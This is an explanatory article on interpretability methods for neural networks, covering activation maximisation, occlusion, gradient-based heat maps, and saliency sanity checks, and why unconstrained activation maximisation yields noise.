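# Activation maximisation and regularised input reconstruction for visualising what neural network units respond to

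## What does it mean for a unit to respond to something?

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying trained neural networks. A researcher picks one number that a network computes on the way to its answer, holds the network fixed, and changes an input image little by little until that number is large. The finished image should give some idea of what makes the number large, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur, or a dog's head. Input reconstruction, a related technique, starts from the many numbers in one stage of the network and searches for an image that would produce them. Both techniques belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside networks whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. How much such an image reveals depends on what "responding" means, which depends on how the network computes the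 numbers.

### From pixels to activations

A network receives a colour image as an array of numbers, H pixels high, W pixels wide and C colours deep, usually three (red, green and blue). Much of the evidence in this field comes from a single network, Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, the name of its entry in a 2014 image-recognition contest. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes its design layer by layer. The network's input is 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528 numbers.

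A layer is one stage of the calculation: an array goes in and another array comes out. The first layer of Inception V1 works on patches of 7 × 7 pixels, in all three colours at once. It multiplies each of the 147 numbers in a patch by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄₇x₁₄₇ + b)

The final step, max(0, ·), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and its result, a, is called an activation. A neuron is the whole calculation at one place in the image. The layer repeats it with the same weights at every second pixel across and down, which produces a 112 × 112 map of where the pattern in the weights occurs and how strongly. Each such map is called a channel, and the first layer has 64 of them, each with its own weights. Later layers treat these channels much as the first layer treats the image's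 colour channels.

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the image that can affect its activation. In the first layer, it is 7 × 7 pixels. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and by the next 3 × 3 convolution the receptive field is 19 × 19 pixels. It keeps growing with depth, while the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels rises. The last convolutional stage has a grid of 7 × 7 positions and 1,024 channels.

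The network ends by averaging each of those 1,024 channels over all positions and combining the averages, with one more set of weights, into 1,000 scores, one for each category it can name. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of category k, and the sum runs over all categories. Maximising a category's probability is different from maximising its logit, because the probability also rises when other logits fall. For example, if three categories have logits 5, 5 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.50. If the second logit falls to 0, the first category's probability rises to about 0.99, although its own logit has not changed. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, warns that lowering the alternatives is often the easiest way to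 raise a class probability, and reports that maximising logits produces better images.

A unit is any single number of this kind that we choose to study. It can be one neuron at one position, a whole channel summed over its positions, a logit, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Many papers loosely call any of these a "neuron" or "feature".

Activation maximisation needs one more piece, the input gradient. During training, a procedure called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how the network's error would change if that weight moved slightly, and the training program then adjusts the weights. With the weights frozen, the same procedure can work out how one unit's activation would change if each number in the image moved slightly. The result, written ∂a/∂x, is an array of the same shape as the image. For a small change δ to the image x,

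a(x + δ) ≈ a(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

so a small step along the gradient raises the activation. For a first-layer neuron that is already active, the gradient is simply its weights, whatever the image. For one whose sum is negative, the ReLU holds the output at zero and the gradient is zero too, so a silent neuron offers no direction to follow. Deeper in the network the gradient depends on which earlier neurons happen to be active, and it can differ completely between two photographs. It describes the neighbourhood of one image and nothing further away.

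### ImageNet and the images that count

The weights of Inception V1 come from training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) dates the collection to 2009; its categories follow WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. However, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a much smaller set, the 2012 data of a yearly contest. This set has about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, in 1,000 categories. The organisers chose the categories so that none contains another, which means "dog" cannot be a category because "Siberian husky" is one (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

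The categories a network is trained to distinguish affect what its units respond to. In *Zoom In*, an OpenAI study of Inception V1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note that an ImageNet classifier has to separate about a hundred kinds of dog, and they found many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. A network trained on other pictures might well have few such neurons.

Inception V1 won the 2014 classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67%, the share of images for which the right label was not among the five highest-scoring ones. That result combined seven networks, each run on 144 crops of every image. Interpretability researchers study a single network, which had an error of 10.07% when run on one crop per image.

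Photographs are a tiny fraction of the inputs that such a network can process. With 256 brightness levels for each of 150,528 numbers, the count of possible images has more than 362,000 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. The natural image distribution is the unknown probability distribution that photographs of the world come from, and a training set is a sample of it or of part of it. Every unit has an activation for every possible array, but training shaped those activations using only photographs. Asking what a unit responds to can therefore mean asking about all arrays or only about the images that the network will meet in use, and the answers can differ greatly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show that an unconstrained search for an image that strongly activates a unit often produces fine-grained noise with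 no recognisable content. Such images are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Nguyen et al. therefore want to keep the search close to natural images.

### From the cat's cortex to the preferred stimulus

Neuroscientists had asked the same question about brain cells decades earlier. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting small spots of light, or black dots on a bright background, onto the retina. They made no progress for about a month. Then, as Hubel (1981) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, a cell "went off like a machine gun" as they were sliding a glass plate with a black dot on it into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow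 cast on the retina by the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and it fired only when that line was within a narrow range of angles.

Hubel and Wiesel published the first of these findings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). Their much larger survey, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". For a simple cell, they could map, spot by spot, the regions where light raised the firing rate and the regions where light lowered it. Many of these cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly reduce or abolish the response. Diffuse light over the whole field had little effect because the two kinds of region cancelled out. This behaviour is close to that of a weighted sum followed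 by a ReLU, with positive weights along a strip and negative weights beside it.

The maps were valuable because Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a simple cell's map to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to a shape they had not yet shown it. They could not do this for the other 70 cells, which they called "complex". One of these cells did not respond to spots of any size, and they found only by trying many shapes that a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field would make it respond.

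A stimulus that makes a cell fire strongly became known as its preferred stimulus. Nguyen and his co-authors apply the idea to artificial networks, where the experimenter has two advantages. The experimenter can easily run every image in a large collection through the network and keep those that activate a unit most. Because all the weights are known, the experimenter can also compute how changes to the input would affect the unit's activation, and use this gradient to adjust an image instead of relying on trial and error. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and others introduced this second approach in 2009 under the name activation maximisation.

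### Excites, detects, uses

The glass plate example shows how a correct observation can be misinterpreted. The cell did fire when the slide went in, but it wasn't responding to the dot, as one would naturally assume. Nguyen and colleagues give an equivalent example for networks. Suppose that a unit has a high activation for a photograph of a bird on a branch. The cause may be the bird, the branch, or perhaps just a thin dark line against a pale background. The activation is one number computed from everything in the receptive field, so it doesn't show which part of the image produced it.

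They also found a real case of this in a network that writes captions. They synthesised images that made it output "A bird is sitting on a branch", but the images showed branches and trees without any birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird that the network had captioned correctly and erased the bird. The new caption still mentioned a bird. They were exciting a whole sentence rather than one unit, but the ambiguity is the same, and they needed the edited photograph to resolve it.

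Three different claims about the bird unit are easy to confuse. The first, that this photograph excites the unit, is a measurement that anyone with a copy of the network can quickly check. The only subtlety is the scale, since an activation of 8 is high or low only relative to the same unit's activations for other images.

Saying that the unit detects birds is a much stronger claim, because it covers images that nobody has tried. The unit's activation would have to be high for birds in many poses and settings, and low for images without birds. A collection of images that strongly activate the unit cannot establish this alone, because it omits any birds that did not activate the unit, and some units respond to several unrelated things. The claim also depends on which images are considered. If every bird in a dataset sits on a branch and every branch has a bird, a bird detector and a branch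 detector will have much the same activations on every image, and more images of the same kind will not distinguish them.

The claim that the network uses the unit to recognise birds is about what later layers do with the unit's output. Activation maximisation on a unit in the middle of a network involves no later layers, so the resulting image gives no direct evidence of use. A network can also detect a feature without using it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes this geometrically: a layer may give inputs with and without whiskers clearly separate activations, and a later layer may then map both groups to the same output. Olah and colleagues treat use as a separate item of evidence in their study of the vision model Inception V1. They give seven arguments that certain units detect curves, and only one examines which later units use them, such as units for circles and spirals.

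The clearest examples of a unit detecting one thing and being used for another are in language models, where the input is text and the units are often directions in a layer's activations. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it shifts the model's output towards war. The two topics are linked by phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but the effect on the output would be hard to guess from a list of texts that excite the unit. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports a similar unit that is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on".

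Gur-Arieh and his co-authors compared several ways of writing a short description of a unit, for about 12,000 units in four language models. To test the input side, they had another model write sentences that should activate the unit according to the description, and sentences that should not, and checked which set had the higher average activation. To test the output side, they amplified the unit while its language model generated text, then had a judge model use the description to pick that text out of three sets. Descriptions based on the inputs that most activated the unit generally did better than output-based ones on the first test and worse on the second, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of description worked best.

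*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey, recommends describing a component by both what activates it and what its activation causes, and treating either description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. At least some tests have to be interventions. According to *From Input to Output* (2026), in the middle layers of a language model, neither the inputs that excite a unit nor a direct reading of its direction as output words reliably describes the unit's effect. The paper proposes changing the unit in texts where it is already active and measuring how the logits change.

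## What kinds of method connect inputs with activations?

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) divides the visualisation methods of its time into three classes. Input modification methods change part of an image and measure the effect on a unit's activation. Deconvolutional methods trace an activation back to the pixels that contributed to it. Input reconstruction methods create an image that would produce the activations the researcher has chosen. Researchers can also find out what a unit responds to by searching a collection for images that excite it.

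The 2016 taxonomy dates from when work on visualising convolutional networks was about three years old, and later surveys divide the field differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) covers only methods that give each part of an input a score, and divides those into four families. The 2016 classes are still a convenient introduction to the older methods, but they don't separate methods that explain the network's response to one image from methods that describe a unit in general. Confusing the two makes it easy to misread a picture.

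### Collecting dataset examples

The simplest method is to select the images in a collection that activate the unit most. It falls outside the three classes and requires no gradients or knowledge of the weights. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this for channels of a network trained on ImageNet, and showed each channel's nine strongest activations with the image patches that caused them.

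The result is a set of real images that shows what the unit responds to in general, though the evidence is limited to the images in the collection. It doesn't show which part of each image mattered. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches that activated it most strongly seemed to have little in common. When Zeiler and Fergus traced the activations back to the pixels, they found that the channel was responding to grass in the background, not the objects in the foreground.

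### Occlusion

Occlusion, the main example of input modification, is a direct way to find the part that matters. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for convolutional networks. It takes one image and one unit, and works as follows:

1. Run the original image x through the network and record the unit's activation, a(x).
2. Cover a small square of the image with grey, run the altered image, and record the new activation.
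3. Write the difference on a map, at the position of the square.
4. Move the square by a fixed step and repeat until it has crossed the whole image.

The value of the map at position p is

h(p) = a(x) − a(x with the square at p covered)

A large positive value means the activation depended on that region, and a negative value means covering the region raised the activation. Together the values form a heat map, an array laid over the image that shows how much each part mattered. The procedure uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any network, but it is slow. An image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 625 runs with a 32-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time.

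In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, covering a dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". When the square covered the face but not a nearby ball, the network predicted "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus also made separate maps for a channel in the fifth layer and for the network's final prediction, and these could differ. In a photograph of a car, the most active channel responded to the lettering on the car, while the prediction depended most on the wheel.

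The colour of the square affects the result because the network still processes the covered region, and a plain square is itself a pattern. A grey square adds four sharp edges to a white wall but almost none to a grey road. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so the activation might change because of the ones the square added. Grün and colleagues found in their experiments that the colour changed how important the covered regions appeared. Their software lets the user pick a colour or fill the square with random pixel values, an idea they took from a 2014 paper by Bolei Zhou and others. Random values are less likely to create a new shape, but a square of static is also unlike anything in a photograph.

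### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Deconvolutional methods need the network's weights as well as an image and a unit. They pass a signal backwards from the unit to the input, one layer at a time. This gives a value for every pixel, and the result again applies only to that image.

The class takes its name from the deconvnet that Zeiler and Fergus used. They run the image forwards and record the position of each value that pooling keeps, which is the largest in its neighbourhood. These positions are called switches. They then set every activation in the unit's layer to zero except the one they want to study. To go back through a pooling step, they return each value to its recorded position, set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters in reverse. Repeating these steps down to the pixels gives a picture that resembles a small piece of the original image.

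Plain backpropagation computes the input gradient ∂a/∂x. Karen Simonyan and others applied it to this problem in 2013. Jost Tobias Springenberg and others introduced guided backpropagation in 2014 because they wanted sharp pictures from a network they had built without max-pooling, which had no switches for a deconvnet to use.

These three methods treat convolutions in the same way and differ at the ReLU. Suppose that three neurons had the values 2, −1 and 3 before the ReLU on the forward pass, and that the signal coming back from the layer above is −1, 2 and 4:

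| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Backpropagation passes on | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Backpropagation blocks the signal at the second neuron, which was silent and so has a gradient of zero. The −1 for the first neuron means that raising that neuron would lower the activation under study. The deconvnet ignores the forward values and blocks negative backward signals, so it discards the −1 and lets a signal through the silent neuron. Guided backpropagation combines both blocking rules, so it passes only positive signals through active neurons. Its pictures are much cleaner than those made from plain gradients, but only plain backpropagation gives the true derivative of the activation.

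Relevance propagation (Sebastian Bach and others, 2015) distributes the network's output score over the pixels. Each neuron passes its share of the score, its relevance R, to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. For instance, if a neuron with a relevance of 8 received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes on 6 and 2. In the basic form, with aᵢ for the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for the weight from i to j,

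Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The pixel values add up to the output score, apart from what the constants b absorb. Most of the many variants treat positive and negative contributions differently. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer vision models, need special rules because some of their weightings depend on the input. According to *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), several of these rules keep these weightings fixed at the values they had for the input being explained.

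A class activation map is simpler, but it requires a network that averages its last channels over all positions just before the output, as Inception V1 does. The map for a category is the sum of these channels, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to that category. In Inception V1 this gives a 7 × 7 grid whose average is the category's logit, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM works on other networks by using averaged gradients in place of the output weights, and it sets negative values in the map to zero. Multiplying the result by a guided backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has finer detail.

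### Do the heat maps depend on the network?

Zeiler and Fergus checked some of their deconvnet pictures with occlusion, and the channel's activation fell when the square covered the structure in the picture. Many later users judged heat maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether a map reflects what a network has learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If a method explains what the original network learned, it should produce clearly different maps in both tests.

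Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same picture at every stage, even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a classical edge detector, which uses no neural network, and its output looked strikingly like these maps. For some other methods, which multiply a gradient by the pixel values, the result depended on how the maps were compared. A bird's outline remained visible after many layers had random weights, because an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. But positive and negative values had become scrambled, so the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when it took the signs into account.

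Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation behaves this way. Take a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. Let y be a patch of the image, wᵢ the filters, and vᵢ the weight from filter i to the logit being explained. The patch then contributes to the two kinds of map as follows:

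gradient: Σᵢ vᵢ · wᵢ, over filters with wᵢ · y > 0

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · wᵢ, over the same filters

Every filter that is active on a patch y points partly in the direction of y. The other components of the filters are random and cancel out in a large sum, so the average of the active filters is close to a rescaled copy of y. In the gradient, the weights vᵢ are negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative vᵢ, so the copies add up and the map approximates the image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. The deconvnet behaves similarly if the network includes max-pooling.

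Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, a widely used network from 2014, filter out some patches, such as plain background. Guided backpropagation therefore shows which parts of an image get through these layers, but very little about which parts favour one class over another. To demonstrate this, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient changed a great deal, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same.

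Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the objection to most forms of relevance propagation. Some rules pass on only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, which determine the predicted class, can then do little more than rescale the map. With one of these rules, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image were nearly identical. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative signals influence each other, was the only method they tested that avoided this problem while replacing the gradient with its own rule.

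#### The replies

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the failures might come from the images. If a picture contains one centred object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and an untrained network, so even a good method would fail the test. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. They concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer gradients to guided backpropagation.

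This is compatible with what Nie and colleagues found. Training on the paired images could change which patches the convolutional layers pass on, and a guided map would show this change. The reply doesn't affect the panda experiment, which compared two outputs from one trained network with no randomisation.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Most of them had helped to develop relevance propagation, which had done badly on the test. Their first point is that a method that returned random dots would get nearly the best possible score, because a common measure of similarity between maps depends on how the two vary together.

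They also argued that randomising the upper layers changes less than one might expect, because the lower layers still produce strong activations in the same places. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group with the same number of activations, and the weights above them are random, the chance that the small ones outweigh a positive contribution from the large ones is at most about 3%. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer can leave even the logits much the same, and an accurate map should then stay the same too.

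To compare the randomisation test with another standard, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method scored highest, which kept the colours but removed the texture. The network's confidence fell much faster with guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation than with gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomisation. This shows that guided maps find regions the network needs, which often include edges and objects, but not that the maps can distinguish between two classes. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they want researchers to use the randomisation test only to check for some effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

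#### The position in 2025 and 2026

Sarpong and Commey largely agree that passing is necessary, but that a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, grouped their measures into 41 kinds, and found no consensus on which to use.

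Researchers still apply the check to new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it because its method's maps can look like the output of an edge detector; on 100 images, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomised networks was 0.278. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the rank correlation for a method that scores parts of objects fell from one to zero. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a worse result for a variant of relevance propagation, whose maps kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised.

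The choice of measure can still decide the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the maps that one method produced before and after randomisation shared only 10.9% of their highest-scoring patches, about what chance would give. Yet their cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure. The similarity was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values, and any two such maps tend to score highly. *Playing the Network Backward* instead measures how differently the backward signal travels through the trained and randomised networks. This measure can separate the networks even when their heat maps look too similar for a viewer to tell them apart, so similar maps don't prove that the calculation ignored the weights.

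The same paper points out that errors in these methods now matter more, because researchers use the methods to correct vision models and to locate important components in language models. A sensible minimum check for such work is to compare the maps for two different classes on the same image. If the maps hardly differ, they can't explain why the network chose one class over the other, however well the method scores on randomisation tests.

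### Building an image

Input reconstruction differs from the other two classes because the method produces the image. Grün and colleagues use the name for both activation maximisation and reconstruction from a layer's activations. They group the two because the algorithms are similar, but the methods serve different purposes. Activation maximisation can start from noise and needs no photograph, so it gives information about the unit in general. Reconstruction concerns one photograph and an entire layer, and shows what information about the photograph the layer has kept. In both, the constraints that make the image recognisable can also produce part of what appears in it.

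| Family | Question it answers | What the answer concerns | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | Which images in this collection excite the unit most? | The unit, within the collection | Don't show which part of an image matters; miss whatever the collection lacks |
| Occlusion | Which regions does the activation depend on? | One image | Depends on the colour and size of the patch; covered images are unnatural; slow |
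| Plain backpropagation | Which pixels would alter the activation if they changed slightly? | One image | Noisy; holds only for small changes |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | Which patterns in the image get through to the unit? | One image | Partly copy the image; barely change with the class |
| Relevance propagation | How much of the output score comes from each pixel? | One image | Results depend on the rule; many rules largely ignore the later layers |
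| Class activation maps | Which regions raise the score of this class? | One image | Coarse; the original form needs a particular kind of network |
| Activation maximisation | What image would excite the unit strongly? | The unit in general | Produces noise without constraints; constraints affect the image |
| Reconstruction from a layer | What has the layer kept of this photograph? | One image and one layer | Different images can match equally well; constraints fill the gaps |

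## How does activation maximisation work, and why is the raw result noise?

With the weights fixed, the goal of activation maximisation is to find the image x* with the highest activation:

x* = arg maxₓ a(x)

No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so researchers improve an image in small steps by gradient ascent:

1. Start from an image x₀, usually random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and record the activation a(xₜ).
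3. Compute the input gradient ∂a/∂xₜ by backpropagation.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂a/∂xₜ, where η is the step size.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the activation reaches a chosen level or hardly rises any more, or after a fixed number of steps.

At best the loop finds a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image might activate the unit more strongly. Researchers choose the number of steps from experience. Most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 steps for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

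The original report, *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), used much smaller networks. These were deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, which both learn from unlabelled images. Some had learned from 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and others from 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For units in the second and third layers, Erhan and his colleagues started with an image in which each pixel had a random value between 0 and 1. After every step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

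Some third-layer units of the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits, and units of the patch networks produced gratings and corners. For a given unit, nine random starts mostly led to much the same image, and the image excited that unit more than others. This surprised the researchers, because the search could have had several good answers. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on one image, and the researchers suspected that the method had worked only because their data were simple.

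Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image for their network. They then maximised the score minus a penalty proportional to the squared length of the image. The resulting images showed parts of objects, such as dog faces and fox ears.

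### A unit with two inputs

Both groups limited the length of the image, and a unit small enough to solve by hand shows why some limit is necessary. Let the unit have two inputs and the weights 3 and 4:

a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent reaches (0.3, 0.4), where the activation is 2.5, then (0.6, 0.8), where it is 5. Every further step adds another 2.5, so the activation grows without end and no best input exists. Adding a constraint gives the problem an answer, but the answer depends on the constraint:

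| Constraint | Best input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None exists | Unbounded |
| Length fixed at 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Penalty of half the squared length | (3, 4) | 25 |
| Each input between −1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 7 |

With the length fixed at 1, the activation is 5 times the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. It is largest when the two point the same way, so the best input is (3, 4) divided by its length, 5. With the penalty, the search maximises 3x₁ + 4x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²). The gradient is (3 − x₁, 4 − x₂), which is zero at (3, 4), so that is the best input. Doubling the penalty halves the best input to (1.5, 2) and the activation to 12.5.

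An activation of 25 therefore means little unless we know which constraint produced it. The first two constraints give the same direction, so their images are copies of the weights that differ only in brightness. Limiting each input separately changes the pattern itself, because (1, 1) no longer shows that the second weight is larger. Pixels in a real image are limited in this way. In a deep network, the gradient also changes as the image changes, so a constraint can affect which patterns appear at all.

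### What to maximise

The same loop works for anything the network computes from the image, and the choice of objective affects the resulting picture. In the table, p is a position in a channel, zₖ is the logit of class k, and pₖ is the probability of class k.

| Objective | Quantity | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a | ∂a/∂x |
| A whole channel | Σₚ aₚ | Σₚ ∂aₚ/∂x |
| Class score before the softmax | zₖ | ∂zₖ/∂x |
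| Class probability | pₖ | pₖ (∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x) |
| Log of the probability | log pₖ | ∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σᵢ aᵢ² | 2 Σᵢ aᵢ ∂aᵢ/∂x |

Maximising one neuron changes only the pixels in its receptive field. Maximising a channel adds up the gradients from all positions, so the pattern tends to repeat across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one place in that list as a channel and combine its values over all patches.

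DeepDream, a program that Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka released at Google in 2015, maximises the activations of a whole layer and often starts from a photograph. Its gradient weights each unit by its activation aᵢ, so a unit with an activation of 4 counts four times as much as a unit with an activation of 1. Each step strengthens whatever the layer already responds to, so a cloud that faintly resembles a dog can turn into a dog. The result reflects both the layer and the photograph, and shows little about what any one unit responds to.

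For a class, the choice is between the logit and the probability. The derivatives of the softmax show how much each logit affects the probability:

∂pₖ/∂zₖ = pₖ(1 − pₖ)

∂pₖ/∂zⱼ = −pₖpⱼ, for every other class j

In the earlier example, three classes have logits 5, 5 and 0, and the first two have probabilities of about 0.50. The derivative of the first class's probability is about 0.25 with respect to its own logit, −0.25 with respect to the second and −0.002 with respect to the third. Lowering the second logit slightly therefore increases that probability about as much as raising the first by the same amount. The derivatives with respect to the other logits always add up to the negative of the derivative with respect to the class's own logit.

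Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because the search can raise a class's probability just by suppressing its rivals, and they got poorer images when they tried the probability. *Feature Visualization* mentions another possible explanation for poorer images, that the softmax makes the search harder. With 1,000 classes about equally likely, the class's probability pₖ is 0.001 and its derivative with respect to the class's own logit is also about 0.001, so the search barely moves. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by pₖ, which raises this derivative to 0.999 without changing the balance between the class and its rivals. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over raw probabilities. This is weak evidence for the first explanation, since the logarithm fixes only the small gradients.

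Nguyen and colleagues point out in their 2019 survey that an image made by maximising the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite "impala" as well, perhaps even more strongly, because the two antelopes look alike. To show what is unique to a class, they prefer to maximise the class probability or its logarithm. These objectives also fit a probabilistic account of the method, but they need much stronger constraints to give a clear image.

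### Why the image turns into noise

Limiting the image's norm keeps the activation finite but does not prevent fine-grained noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, tuning the step size does not prevent it either. If the optimisation runs long enough, traces of what the unit detects in photographs tend to appear too, but the noise dominates.

One cause is the sheer number of pixel values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear unit with n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If we move each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the activation rises by

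ε · m · n

For an input the size of Inception V1's, which has 150,528 values, and weights with an average magnitude of 0.01, moving each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, to the activation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is between two and three of the 256 brightness levels and would be hard to see. If the unit were a logit, adding 15 would multiply the odds of its class by more than three million. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the activation by only about 0.04.

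Cancellation also explains why the pattern is so fine. A smooth change, such as brightening a whole region, moves neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so their effects cancel if their weights have opposite signs. A pattern that matches the sign of each pixel's weight avoids this cancellation, so gradient ascent soon fills the image with it.

Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this on a model that separates handwritten threes from sevens with a single weighted sum. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by 0.25 according to the sign of its weight. The pattern they added resembled neither a three nor a seven.

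Whether the argument applies to deep networks depends on how close to linear they are. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a linear approximation predicts the logits well for small changes of this sort. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the altered image lies in a different linear region from the original, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The second result refutes the strict form of the argument, which assumes that the network is exactly linear around each image. But a function can bend slightly in many places and still be close to linear, and activation maximisation needs even less linearity because it computes a new gradient at every step.

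The other cause is the way convolutional networks shrink the image. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced regular patterns in the gradient to strided convolutions, which skip pixels as they move across the image. A pixel's gradient is the sum of contributions from every patch that contains it. The first layer of Inception V1 uses 7-pixel-wide patches placed at every second pixel, so the pixels along a row belong alternately to four patches and to three. In two dimensions, a pixel belongs to 16, 12 or 9 patches. Even if all contributions were equal, the gradient would form a checkerboard, with some pixels receiving almost twice as much as their diagonal neighbours.

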